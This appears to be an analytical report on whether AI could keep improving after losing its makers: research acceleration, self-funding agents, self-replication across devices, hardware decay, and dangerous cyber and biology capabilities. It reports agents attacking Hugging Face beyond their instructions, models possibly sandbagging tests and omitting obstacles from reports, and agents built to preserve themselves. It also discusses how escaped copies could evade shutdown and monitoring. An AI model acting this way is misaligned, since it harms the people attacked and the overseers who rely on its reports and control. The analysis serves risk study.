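The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Much of the difference comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that, based on released models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

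Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster.

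The redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, though they don't show that METR is wrong. METR itself regrets this reliance. The more cautious economics paper isn't a fully independent check either, since its lead author and one of his colleagues work at METR.

Ramez Naam objects to time horizons on the grounds that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. His objection also applies to an index built from benchmark scores, but it has less force here because METR's main claim is about the speed of progress. If benchmarks always overstated ability by the same factor, a measured doubling of the growth rate would still be real. The figure would be misleading if models were improving rapidly on tasks that a program can score and much more slowly on everything else. METR lists this possibility among its study's limitations. It also says that Anthropic's progress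 from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model reported much larger gains, saying in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave the polls very little weight, but they are still useful to compare with the benchmark result. If a company's researchers really did 12 times as much work and its progress only doubled, its λ would be roughly 0.3. Either the staff overestimate their gains or something other than their own work, such as waiting for experiments, limits progress.

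### What the speed-up shows about a loop without people

Suppose two companies with 100 researchers each are both progressing twice as fast as before they used AI. In the first, AI makes every researcher twice as productive. In the second, AI systems work by themselves and do as much as another 100 researchers. A chart of benchmark scores would look the same for both. If all the researchers left, research would stop at the first company and continue at about half speed at the second.

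Anthropic seems much closer to the first, since its researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", and Anthropic's automation index records no work at the fully autonomous level. METR did see signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Until they do, its study is good evidence of what Anthropic would lose without AI, but poor evidence of whether AI could continue the work alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes research assistance from an improvement process that is reliable, sustained and highly autonomous.

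Anthropic's inputs were also growing. METR ruled out a faster rise in training compute as the cause, but an ordinary rise would still have contributed to progress before and after October 2025. An abandoned system would lose that contribution as well as the people.

A doubling also doesn't show, by itself, that gains compound. A company that adopts a very good tool can speed up once and then stay at that speed. If the feedback were above 1, the speed would keep rising without any increase in staff or compute. METR thinks there is a significant risk that the acceleration will continue, because it found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

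Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But a year of faster progress at a growing, fully staffed company can't establish that the acceleration compounds.

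### The cost of checking each improvement

Before a system can build on a change, it has to find out whether the change helped. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures this effort as a "tax", the number of tokens a method uses to improve an agent, including those used on attempts it later discards. Agents worked through programming and computer tasks in batches, with 105 tasks in one set and 89 in another, and could learn from each batch before starting the next. Some methods rewrote the agent's harness and others added saved skills or memories, but none changed the weights.

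For the three most elaborate methods, the tax was between 1.1 and 3.9 times the cost of doing the tasks. Checking made up 75% of the tax for a method called Meta-Harness, 78% for EvoSkill and 94% for RRSI. In one test, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-examine existing versions of the agent and 182 million to do the tasks. Between a quarter and a half of the three methods' tax went on changes that the agent never used again.

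A much simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of all three elaborate methods in every setting and used about two-thirds fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the agent looked at its recent failures and revised a note of at most 2,048 tokens, without testing whether the new note was better. It solved 4.7 percentage points more of the tasks than an agent that learned nothing, and used 3.6% more tokens.

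A high cost of checking weakens the feedback in the same way as a training stage that AI can't speed up. If a more capable model could devise and write changes at no cost, but checking cost as much as before, the same budget would produce about a third more improvements with Meta-Harness and only 7% more with RRSI. Better ideas would still help if a larger share of them passed the checks. Checking could also become cheaper if the system learned which changes were worth a full test.

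The experiment may exaggerate the burden of making improvements, because around 100 tasks give an agent little time to make up for the tokens those improvements use. In one setting, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvements and 30 million fewer tokens on the tasks than the note-keeping agent. If it had then stopped updating, it would have needed about 19 more rounds of similar tasks to make up the difference. An agent that runs for years might complete that many. But a system that trains successors would need more computation for its improvements, since testing a new training method can require a whole training run.

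The note-keeping agent was cheap partly because the benchmark provided free feedback on which tasks it had failed. Most self-improving systems depend on similar feedback. *MetaRSI / RSI2*, a 2026 survey of 45 such systems, found that 69% measured their progress against something a machine could check, such as software tests or an answer key. An abandoned system that had outgrown its makers' tests would also have to pay for this feedback.

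## Checking what an AI needs to keep running without its makers

An abandoned system would have to obtain more than feedback. People own the computer a model runs on, supply power to the building, and replace the parts that break. If a system is merely unattended, like an agent working through a long weekend, its makers still provide all of this. The problem arises when these arrangements have to continue after the people who made them are gone.

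### Whose account it is and who pays the bill

Suppose a developer abandons an agent and leaves $10,000 in a prepaid account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) mentions one model whose developer reports running costs of about a dollar an hour. At that price the money lasts almost 14 months. If the agent also rents eight training chips for, say, $20 an hour in total, the money lasts less than three weeks. Unless more money came in, an abandoned agent could therefore do research for only a short time, though it could idle for much longer.

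Many agents would have no fixed balance. Their bills would go to a company's card, and they would keep running as long as the company existed and nobody questioned the invoice. The dormant agents that Arrakis Security found, still holding valid credentials months after their last use, probably have this arrangement. Such an agent can stop running because a card expires, an administrator resets a shared password, or a liquidator closes a bankrupt firm's accounts. Many agents also don't hold their own weights. They send each request to a model on an AI company's servers, so they stop working when that company retires the model, unless they can switch to another.

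An AI running on rented cloud servers doesn't need its makers to handle repairs, as long as someone pays the bill. The provider's technicians replace failed machines for all customers and don't need to know what is running on them. An agent on a computer under someone's desk has no technicians to rely on, and the first failed drive could end it.

Opening a new account is harder than keeping an old one. AI Central's *Payment Required* describes agents that can plan a research project but stop at a sign-up page until a person supplies credentials. Companies are removing some of these barriers for commercial reasons. A protocol called x402 lets an agent pay a website's quoted price in digital currency without registering. Amazon's and Cloudflare's networks already support it, though neither company has addressed how to charge European sales tax to an anonymous wallet. But Qu and colleagues point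 out that even an agent with plenty of money stops when its host shuts down the machine it runs on.

### Agents that have to earn their running costs

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding if its expected income over some period at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

R is the agent's revenue, and the last term covers work it has to redo. In one of their examples, a developer reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At a dollar an hour, running it for a week would cost $168 and leave about $32, which is close to break-even. But the hourly figure comes from a different model, so this agent's costs could have been much higher, and one good week is weak evidence of what it would earn later.

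Continuing to improve costs an agent far more than staying in business. Even a steady $32 a week would pay for very little research. At that rate, the agent would need six years to save the $10,000 that METR allowed for a single attempt at speeding up a small model's training.

Freelance jobs pay more, but the agent has to finish them. Qu and colleagues report success rates as low as 2.5% for leading agents on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that approximates real freelance projects. At that rate, an agent makes an average of 40 attempts for each job a client accepts, so that job has to pay 40 times what an attempt costs for the agent to break even. Newer agents may do much better, and at a 25% success rate the job would have to pay only four times the cost of an attempt.

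*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the real situation by running six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a fixed monthly budget and was considered dead if it ran out of money. The agents had no assigned task. The researchers removed default instructions that discouraged the agents from acting to preserve themselves, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary agent would try to preserve itself.

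Early on, a timer woke one agent every five minutes, at a few cents each time. The agent spent most of its daily budget overnight on waking up and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. The agents posted in bulk and drew little response. They ran into blocked payment channels and failed logins while their budgets shrank, and they shifted towards more distinctive writing and building relationships. Within those twelve weeks, the agents earned their first outside income.

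People also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and built changes that the agents had requested. Masumori and colleagues explain that an agent can't yet obtain an identity or a wallet by itself, so people had to stand in for an environment that doesn't yet exist. They present the work as a proof of concept. It is decent evidence that agents change their behaviour when money runs short, but almost no evidence that they can earn enough to cover their running costs.

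Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes a similar project called Automaton, built by a 21-year-old developer. It starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, may build websites or sell services, and stops when the wallet is empty. If it makes a profit, it can pay for a copy of itself, though this rule isn't evidence that it has made any profit. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that such experiments might build something like a survival instinct into an AI, which is a fair worry about the design.

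The largest sums have come from speculation. Qu and colleagues cite a BBC headline describing Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and wallet, as a "crypto millionaire". They say most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke currencies, which a change in one platform's rules could cut off. The income also depends on people finding the project entertaining. Still, a million dollars would pay for a lot of computing, so a rich abandoned agent is more plausible than the OpenLife agents' money troubles suggest.

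Qu and colleagues think self-funding agents may be possible soon, because running costs are falling and an agent needs only one profitable niche. That seems reasonable, but they deliberately assume that the agent keeps the goal its developer gave it. An agent that met all their conditions would support the claim that a system could keep pursuing its makers' goal, but wouldn't show whether it could choose a new one.

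### Surviving out of the makers' reach

A system that has shut out its makers needs the same things, but people will be trying to take them away. The argument that it could survive is that computers belong to millions of owners in many countries, files are easy to copy, and no single person can switch everything off. According to Qu and colleagues, the copies survive as a group if new ones start up faster than people shut down the old ones.

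Models' scores on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% in about two and a half years. But AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. For example, a model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would succeed about 13% of the time if one failure ended the attempt. Being able to try again would improve its chances, but failed attempts might alert people.

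In newer work from Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that small models may be months away from copying themselves between household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion weights could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Those tests left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

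They also expect the AI to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. At three days per doubling, one copy would become a million in about two months if nobody interfered and there were enough vulnerable devices. The copies would be hard to get rid of because there would be no central point to shut down.

A system scattered across household devices would also be very poor at research. A model small enough for a television box is far weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, which failed at open-ended research with a rented machine and $3,000 of credits. Training a successor requires chips to exchange large amounts of data quickly, and a million household devices on home internet connections can't do that well. Being small and scattered would therefore help a system survive but make it harder for the system to improve. A system on rented data-centre chips could do real research, but its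 invoices and address would make it easier to trace.

The usual reply to fears about such a system is that it would fall behind the AI that laboratories build. It would have to hide, earn or steal money, and replace the machines it lost, while competing with laboratories that have far more compute and do not have to hide. Growing would help it catch up but also make it easier to find. By the time it could threaten anyone, people would have stronger AI systems to use against it.

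This argument is good as long as the laboratories keep making progress. If they slowed down because their own systems had become dangerous, the escaped AI would have no reason to slow down too. The argument's defenders answer that a world able to organise a slowdown could also cut off most of the escaped AI's compute. Perhaps it could, but I expect that finding an unknown number of copies would take longer than persuading a few known companies to stop, and the AI could use the extra time.

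A fugitive AI might also keep up without doing any research. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and AISI reported in 2025 that the best of these trailed the best closed models by four to eight months. A system could switch to each new release and stay that far behind for as long as developers kept publishing them. But it would depend on other people's progress, and it would be handing its work to a model with its own goals, the danger that Salib thought would make an AI hesitate.

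An AI system could continue its own development after losing its makers even if it fell behind. A program that improved by 1% a year on stolen machines would count. But falling behind would limit how much anyone should worry about that program and how long it could withstand people with better tools.

### From quartz mines to power stations

In all of these cases, people still run the power stations and make the chips, which nobody would do after human extinction. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed the concept of a "self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to describe what would then be needed. It is a set of AI systems, together with their machines and supply chain, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

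To keep running, the AI systems would first need robots to maintain the power supply, buildings and cooling, and eventually to replace all of them. For a while, the systems could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that, more copies would require more hardware. Cotra traces the supply chain from mines that produce very pure quartz, through silicon wafers and the lithography machines that etch circuits into them, to new data centres and the power stations that supply them. Over longer periods, the systems would need substitutes for materials that ran out and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

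Today's AI systems clearly can't keep themselves running without people, as Planned Obsolescence acknowledges. An AI would need the physical equipment to do so as well as the ability. If people still maintained power stations by hand when everyone died, an AI capable of running maintenance robots would have none to run. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage of her definition, because it makes the forecast depend on what companies have built as well as on what a model could do in principle.

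### How fast the chips and the power would fail

A system that wasn't self-sufficient would have to rely on the hardware it already had. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides failure data for estimating how long that hardware would last. During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, faulty chips caused 148 unexpected interruptions and faults in their attached memory caused another 72. Those 220 failures equal 1.34% of the number of chips, and at that rate the annual figure would be about 9%.

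If 9% of the surviving chips fail each year and nobody repairs them, the share left after t years is 0.91^t. Chips usually sit in servers of eight, and a system that needed all eight chips in a server to work would lose servers much faster than it lost chips, as the last column shows.

| Years without repair | Chips still working | Servers with all eight chips working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 47% |
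| 5 | 62% | 2% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 15% | Practically none |

A well-designed system would keep running on seven chips, or six, so the middle column is closer to what it could achieve. The 9% failure rate is rough. Some of Meta's faulty chips probably worked again after a reset, which would make the permanent failure rate lower. Hardware also tends to have more faults in its first months and at the end of its life. The calculation leaves out failures of switches, cables, fans and power supplies. An AI might stretch its supply by keeping half its chips switched off as spares, if idle chips last longer, but it would do half as much work in the meantime. And since a shrinking stock of chips slows improvement, the AI would make less progress each year in learning how to replace them.

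Meta needed significant manual work only three times in those 54 days, because software handled the other interruptions. This suggests that a system left alone could keep running for a while. Software can restart a job on a working machine, but it can't repair broken ones, so the system would eventually run out of working machines.

The chips would probably outlast the electricity by years. In August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without the controllers noticing. Over the next two hours, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company hadn't cut back, and each line shut off automatically. The controllers didn't know how serious this was and failed to respond in time. Other lines overloaded, and about 50 million people lost power (US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004).

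Thousands of people looked after that grid, and poor information in one control room was enough to bring much of it down. A grid with no operators might last hours or days, depending on the weather and on what broke first. Suddenly losing its customers would also disrupt it, because generators have to match demand from moment to moment and shut down to avoid damage when they can't. Coal plants need someone to move the coal, and gas plants need pressure in the pipelines. Hydroelectric dams might run longest, but only if their power lines stayed up.

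Data centres have backup generators to cover gaps in grid power. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Many operators store more and arrange deliveries, but those deliveries would stop. The best case is a small off-grid site with its own solar panels and batteries. The panels might work for decades, but the chips, batteries or cooling pumps would fail sooner. An AI running at such a site could keep running for years with a small part of its former computing power. Anywhere else, it would probably have a few days to take over the power supply.

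### The parts a factory can't make for itself

To keep running after its hardware wears out, an AI would need industry that could reproduce itself. NASA studied this in a 1980 summer project, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The team designed a Moon factory that would start with about 100 tons of equipment, extract metals and other materials from lunar soil, and use them to build a second factory within about a year.

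The team used the word "closure" for the share of a factory's needs that the factory could meet itself. They thought such a factory could make more than nine-tenths of its own mass, and suggested shipping the rest from Earth. The rest would be light, intricate parts such as computer chips, precision instruments and ball bearings, which they called "vitamin" parts because a factory needs only small quantities of them but can't do without them.

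These parts are hard to make locally because each one creates new requirements. A factory that lacks ball bearings can add a machine to grind them, but that machine needs a motor, a control chip and very accurate bearings of its own, so the list of missing parts may get longer. The first 90% is comparatively easy because bulky items such as beams and panels come from a few simple processes. A chip weighs only a few grams, but making one requires some of the most complicated equipment ever built.

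Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 96% of its own mass. With regular shipments, it needs only 4 tons of "vitamin parts", the parts it can't make, for each copy. If shipments stop, it can copy itself only until its stock of those parts runs out. An AI on Earth would be in this position after human extinction, with whatever parts it found in warehouses.

An AI would have one large advantage over the lunar factory, because the mines, chip plants and machine tools already exist. It would have to keep an industry going instead of starting one from a seed. But that industry is spread across the world, and a missing part from one country can stop a plant in another.

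### Ten years, fifty years or never

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they explain why their forecasts differ, and they agree on more than a reader would expect from the forecasts alone.

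Cotra and Lee both accept that humanoid robots exist in the thousands and aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the main obstacle is their software, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make robots useful without better bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Robots can dance, but a human hand can feel how hard to grip something without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

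Lee's strongest evidence is the slow spread of a much simpler machine, the delivery robot. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back. One company is a small sample, but Waymo's driverless taxis have also spread slowly.

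Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee about dates could come from how many robots each thinks an AI would need. Cotra says a reasonably large AI population would need millions of bodies, while Lee talks of 100 million or a billion. Cotra supposes that companies make about 10,000 humanoids a year. If output doubled every year from that level, the total would pass 10 million in ten years, 100 million in 14 and a billion in 17.

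Durability could matter even more. In the tenth year of that doubling, factories would make about 5 million robots. If each lasted a year, about 5 million would be working at any time. If each lasted a week before something in its elbow wore out, as in Lee's example, fewer than 100,000 would be working, unless other robots could repair them cheaply.

Lee's other argument concerns tacit knowledge, meaning what skilled people know how to do but have never written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers each know which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

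Cotra has two answers. The first is that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before then, since chip plants can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. The second is that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee is unsure about the first because he doubts that workers are what limits a plant's output. The second is more convincing for an AI with plenty of time than for one whose chips are failing. If restarting production took twenty years, 15% of the original chips would be left. An AI would need to learn much faster than Lee expects people to, or to have been running the plants by itself before the last person died.

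Cotra also thinks a very capable AI might do without humanoid robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common materials. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Trends in robotics won't settle this disagreement, which is about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could invent something radically new.

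They name observations that would change their minds about the more ordinary route:

| What happens in the next few years | Effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|
| General-purpose robot control stops improving | Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer |
| Machines take over few additional tasks in chip plants and power stations | Cotra would conclude that progress was slower than she had thought |
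| Humanoid robots become numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even with clumsy hands | Lee would think self-sufficiency could come relatively soon |
| Specialised robots advance quickly but companies build few humanoids | Lee would take it as a sign that people remain essential |

Lee and Cotra could disagree about the last of these. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot to do it all. This is close to NASA's closure problem, with people as the "vitamin part" that has to be supplied from outside. If he is right, AI could transform industry and still be unable to keep running without us. Cotra would count the same change as progress, since most of the chain would run without people.

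Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and count the people today's AI systems depend on, which she guesses is tens of millions. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least ten years before robots could replace them, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. The count would matter well before it reached zero. Cotra points out that if it fell to a few thousand, an AI might find enough people to coerce or persuade.

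## Judging whether dangerous capabilities would follow

An AI can keep improving after its makers are gone without becoming dangerous. An agent that spends ten years speeding up a timetable program may produce only a faster timetable program. A dangerous capability here means an ability to cause serious harm on a large scale, such as by breaking into well-protected computer networks or designing a new disease. After human extinction there would be no people left to harm, so the question matters for systems that are unattended, abandoned or shut out.

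### Three routes and a test for each

Continued development could lead to a dangerous capability in three ways. The idea that people supplied may have been dangerous from the start. General improvement may produce the capability as a by-product. Or the system may build a successor whose goals differ from the ones people first set.

| Route | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous idea | An agent has instructions to keep finding ways into other people's computers | Suppose the system does exactly what the instruction says, and does it perfectly. Would serious harm follow? |
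| By-product | An agent that is supposed to get better at mathematical proofs also becomes able to break into networks | Give every version the same test of a dangerous ability that nobody trained it for. Does the score rise with general ability? |
| Changed goals | A system meant to make software secure trains a successor that only values passing security checks | Put the successor where the original goal and a likely substitute call for different actions. Which does it follow? |

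The makers can apply the test for a dangerous idea before they leave, because it requires only the instruction. The answer often depends on who receives the results. During testing, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was reporting them to the software's maintainers. An abandoned agent doing the same work would keep adding to a list of working attacks. Nobody would report the flaws, and anyone who found the list could use it.

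This test leaves out harm that an AI causes by departing from its instructions, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were taking an evaluation that required them to attack software, but nobody had told them to attack a real company.

### Cyber ability as a by-product

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, which it said had helped engineer itself. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It concluded that Astra was Critical on 1 September, about seven months after it first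 treated a model as High.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an outside measure of the pace. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and two models from spring 2026 substantially exceeded both trends. According to The Decoder, AISI regards these gains as a by-product of broader progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. That is plausible but can't be confirmed from the public record, and if developers also trained their models on security tasks, some of the gain was deliberate.

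AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published in December 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

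The way the models worked supports AISI's view that the ability is a by-product. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's report, which says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. Researchers need the same skills. Unlike the shadow evaluations, Zero Energy also gave the models a clear sign of whether they had succeeded. An AI good enough to continue its own development would therefore probably be good at attacking networks too, even if its makers had only asked it for better proofs.

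Dangerous capabilities may even come before self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the model reached Critical in cybersecurity, it was still below the High level for AI self-improvement. A developer could therefore abandon a system that was already dangerous but could barely improve itself. Money might not limit the system much either, since the $10,000 in the abandoned agent's prepaid account from the earlier example would pay for 59 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

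### How far the Zero Energy result carries

At 95% confidence, twelve successes in twelve runs rule out a true success rate below about 78%, but only on this network. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A security team at a real company would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run.

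A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to break into first, although they still had no login credentials. Mathur quotes AISI's explanation in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error weakens the result as evidence about attacks from outside. It matters less for the comparison between models, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access.

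Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. AISI treats its results as a minimum, since better tools or a larger budget could improve them. So an abandoned agent that could change only its harness might still become a better attacker.

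AISI also ran the tests with the models' safeguards off. Those safeguards make the results less worrying for a product that OpenAI supervises, but they offer less reassurance about a system whose makers are gone. Astra's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of its weights, so a copy would keep it unless someone trained it away. OpenAI's separate monitoring runs on the company's own systems, so it would not cover a copy running elsewhere. An abandoned agent that still sent its requests to OpenAI would remain under that monitoring, which can stop a task automatically.

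An agent built on an open-weight model would have no such monitor unless someone had added one. Haigh expects open models to reach cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on their usual lag behind closed models, but AISI says its measurements of the lag don't predict whether open models will match the jumps of spring 2026.

### Why biology has moved more slowly

*OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (Semafor, 2025) reported that OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025. High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, though OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that this model could. Critical means that a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without people. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late 2026, was still only High. Mowshowitz,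 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that it deserves the Critical label but isn't confident, partly because he worries that models may hold back on tests.

Biology has therefore stayed at High for more than a year, while cybersecurity went from High to Critical in seven months. The step from High to Critical is not equal in the two fields, so comparing the same two models on both kinds of task is more informative. The biology scores below come from OpenAI's tests of skills that could help someone design dangerous organisms, with higher scores being better. Astra's scores are the best among the versions OpenAI tested.

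| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy network | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs | None |
| Predicting how well altered viral shells package their contents | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how small changes affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ranking how well viruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

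Astra also missed the threshold on a fourth test, which involved predicting how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve. OpenAI admits that the thresholds, based partly on a survey of 14 experts, were difficult to set, and the tests only approximate the abilities that would matter. But the upgrade that took a model from no successes to a perfect record on Zero Energy hardly changed two of these three biology scores.

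The need for physical experiments explains part of the difference. An agent attacking a network can often learn within minutes whether an attempt worked, and it can easily try again. In a laboratory, someone has to obtain materials, handle them correctly, and wait for cells to grow. The experiment behind OpenAI's test on viral evolution lasted 30 days. In that time, GPT-6.2 Astra could have finished about 47 runs of median length on Zero Energy, one after another.

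This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's biology tests also run on computers. The models only had to predict results that laboratories had already obtained. Another likely reason is that an AI can practice endlessly on software and get immediate feedback, while biological data exist only where somebody has done the experiment.

Written knowledge is also different from laboratory skill. Astra scored 56% on one set of virology troubleshooting questions, while virologists averaged 22%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In this randomised trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those who could use AI models completed the full sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference of one person. The trial could have missed a modest benefit because so few people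 finished. It also used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much Astra would help.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with new ones, and it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new ones. In that scenario, experts with good laboratories do the physical work. An abandoned AI without robots would have to pay or persuade people to do it, which would slow the AI down and give them a chance to notice what it was doing.

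Computational biology is moving faster. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. Astra's versions reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol's. An AI working alone could therefore improve its biological prediction tools for some time before it needed a laboratory to test their predictions.

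### How a successor could inherit errors

People usually choose much of the data that trains a new model, and they decide how to test it. If the makers are gone, the older model has to do both. A flaw in its goals could then reach the new model through the training data and also affect the test that should have caught it.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on training data. The researchers gave a model a strong liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain sequence and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another version, the first model had learned to behave harmfully, and some of that behaviour also passed to the copy, even though the researchers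 had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so it is most relevant to a system that retrains its own weights or trains a fresh copy of the model it came from. A successor built from scratch would be less exposed to hidden signals, but it could still learn bad habits from the overt content of its training data.

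Good goals might pass down in the same way. Salib argued that an AI can't simply transfer its goals to a successor, because nobody can read them in the weights. The owl experiment suggests that some traits can transfer without anyone reading the weights. But a preference that shows up in only 60% of answers hasn't transferred reliably, and an AI that cared about its goals would want a much more reliable method.

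Tests can pass on errors too. OpenAI has retired a biology test in which models designed pieces of DNA and another AI model, BPNet, predicted how well they would work. A high score meant only that BPNet predicted the DNA would work well. OpenAI concluded that it would become harder to tell whether a new model understood biology better or had learned to reproduce BPNet's mistakes. If each generation of models wrote the tests for the next, tests of research judgement and goals would have the same problem.

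Small errors could also add up. Suppose each successor agrees with its immediate predecessor in 98% of the situations where their goals matter, and later generations never correct the differences. The newest system would agree with the original in about 82% of those situations after ten generations and in about half after 34, even though each version would still closely match the one before it. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the test for changed goals has to compare the newest system with the original goal. Keeping that goal in a fixed file, as Zhang did with Deep Researcher Agent, would preserve its wording, but the newest system would still decide what the words meant.

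Omissions in a system's reports are a further source of error. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller variant were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Without a person to question such a report, a successor system may build on a result without learning that something had gone wrong.

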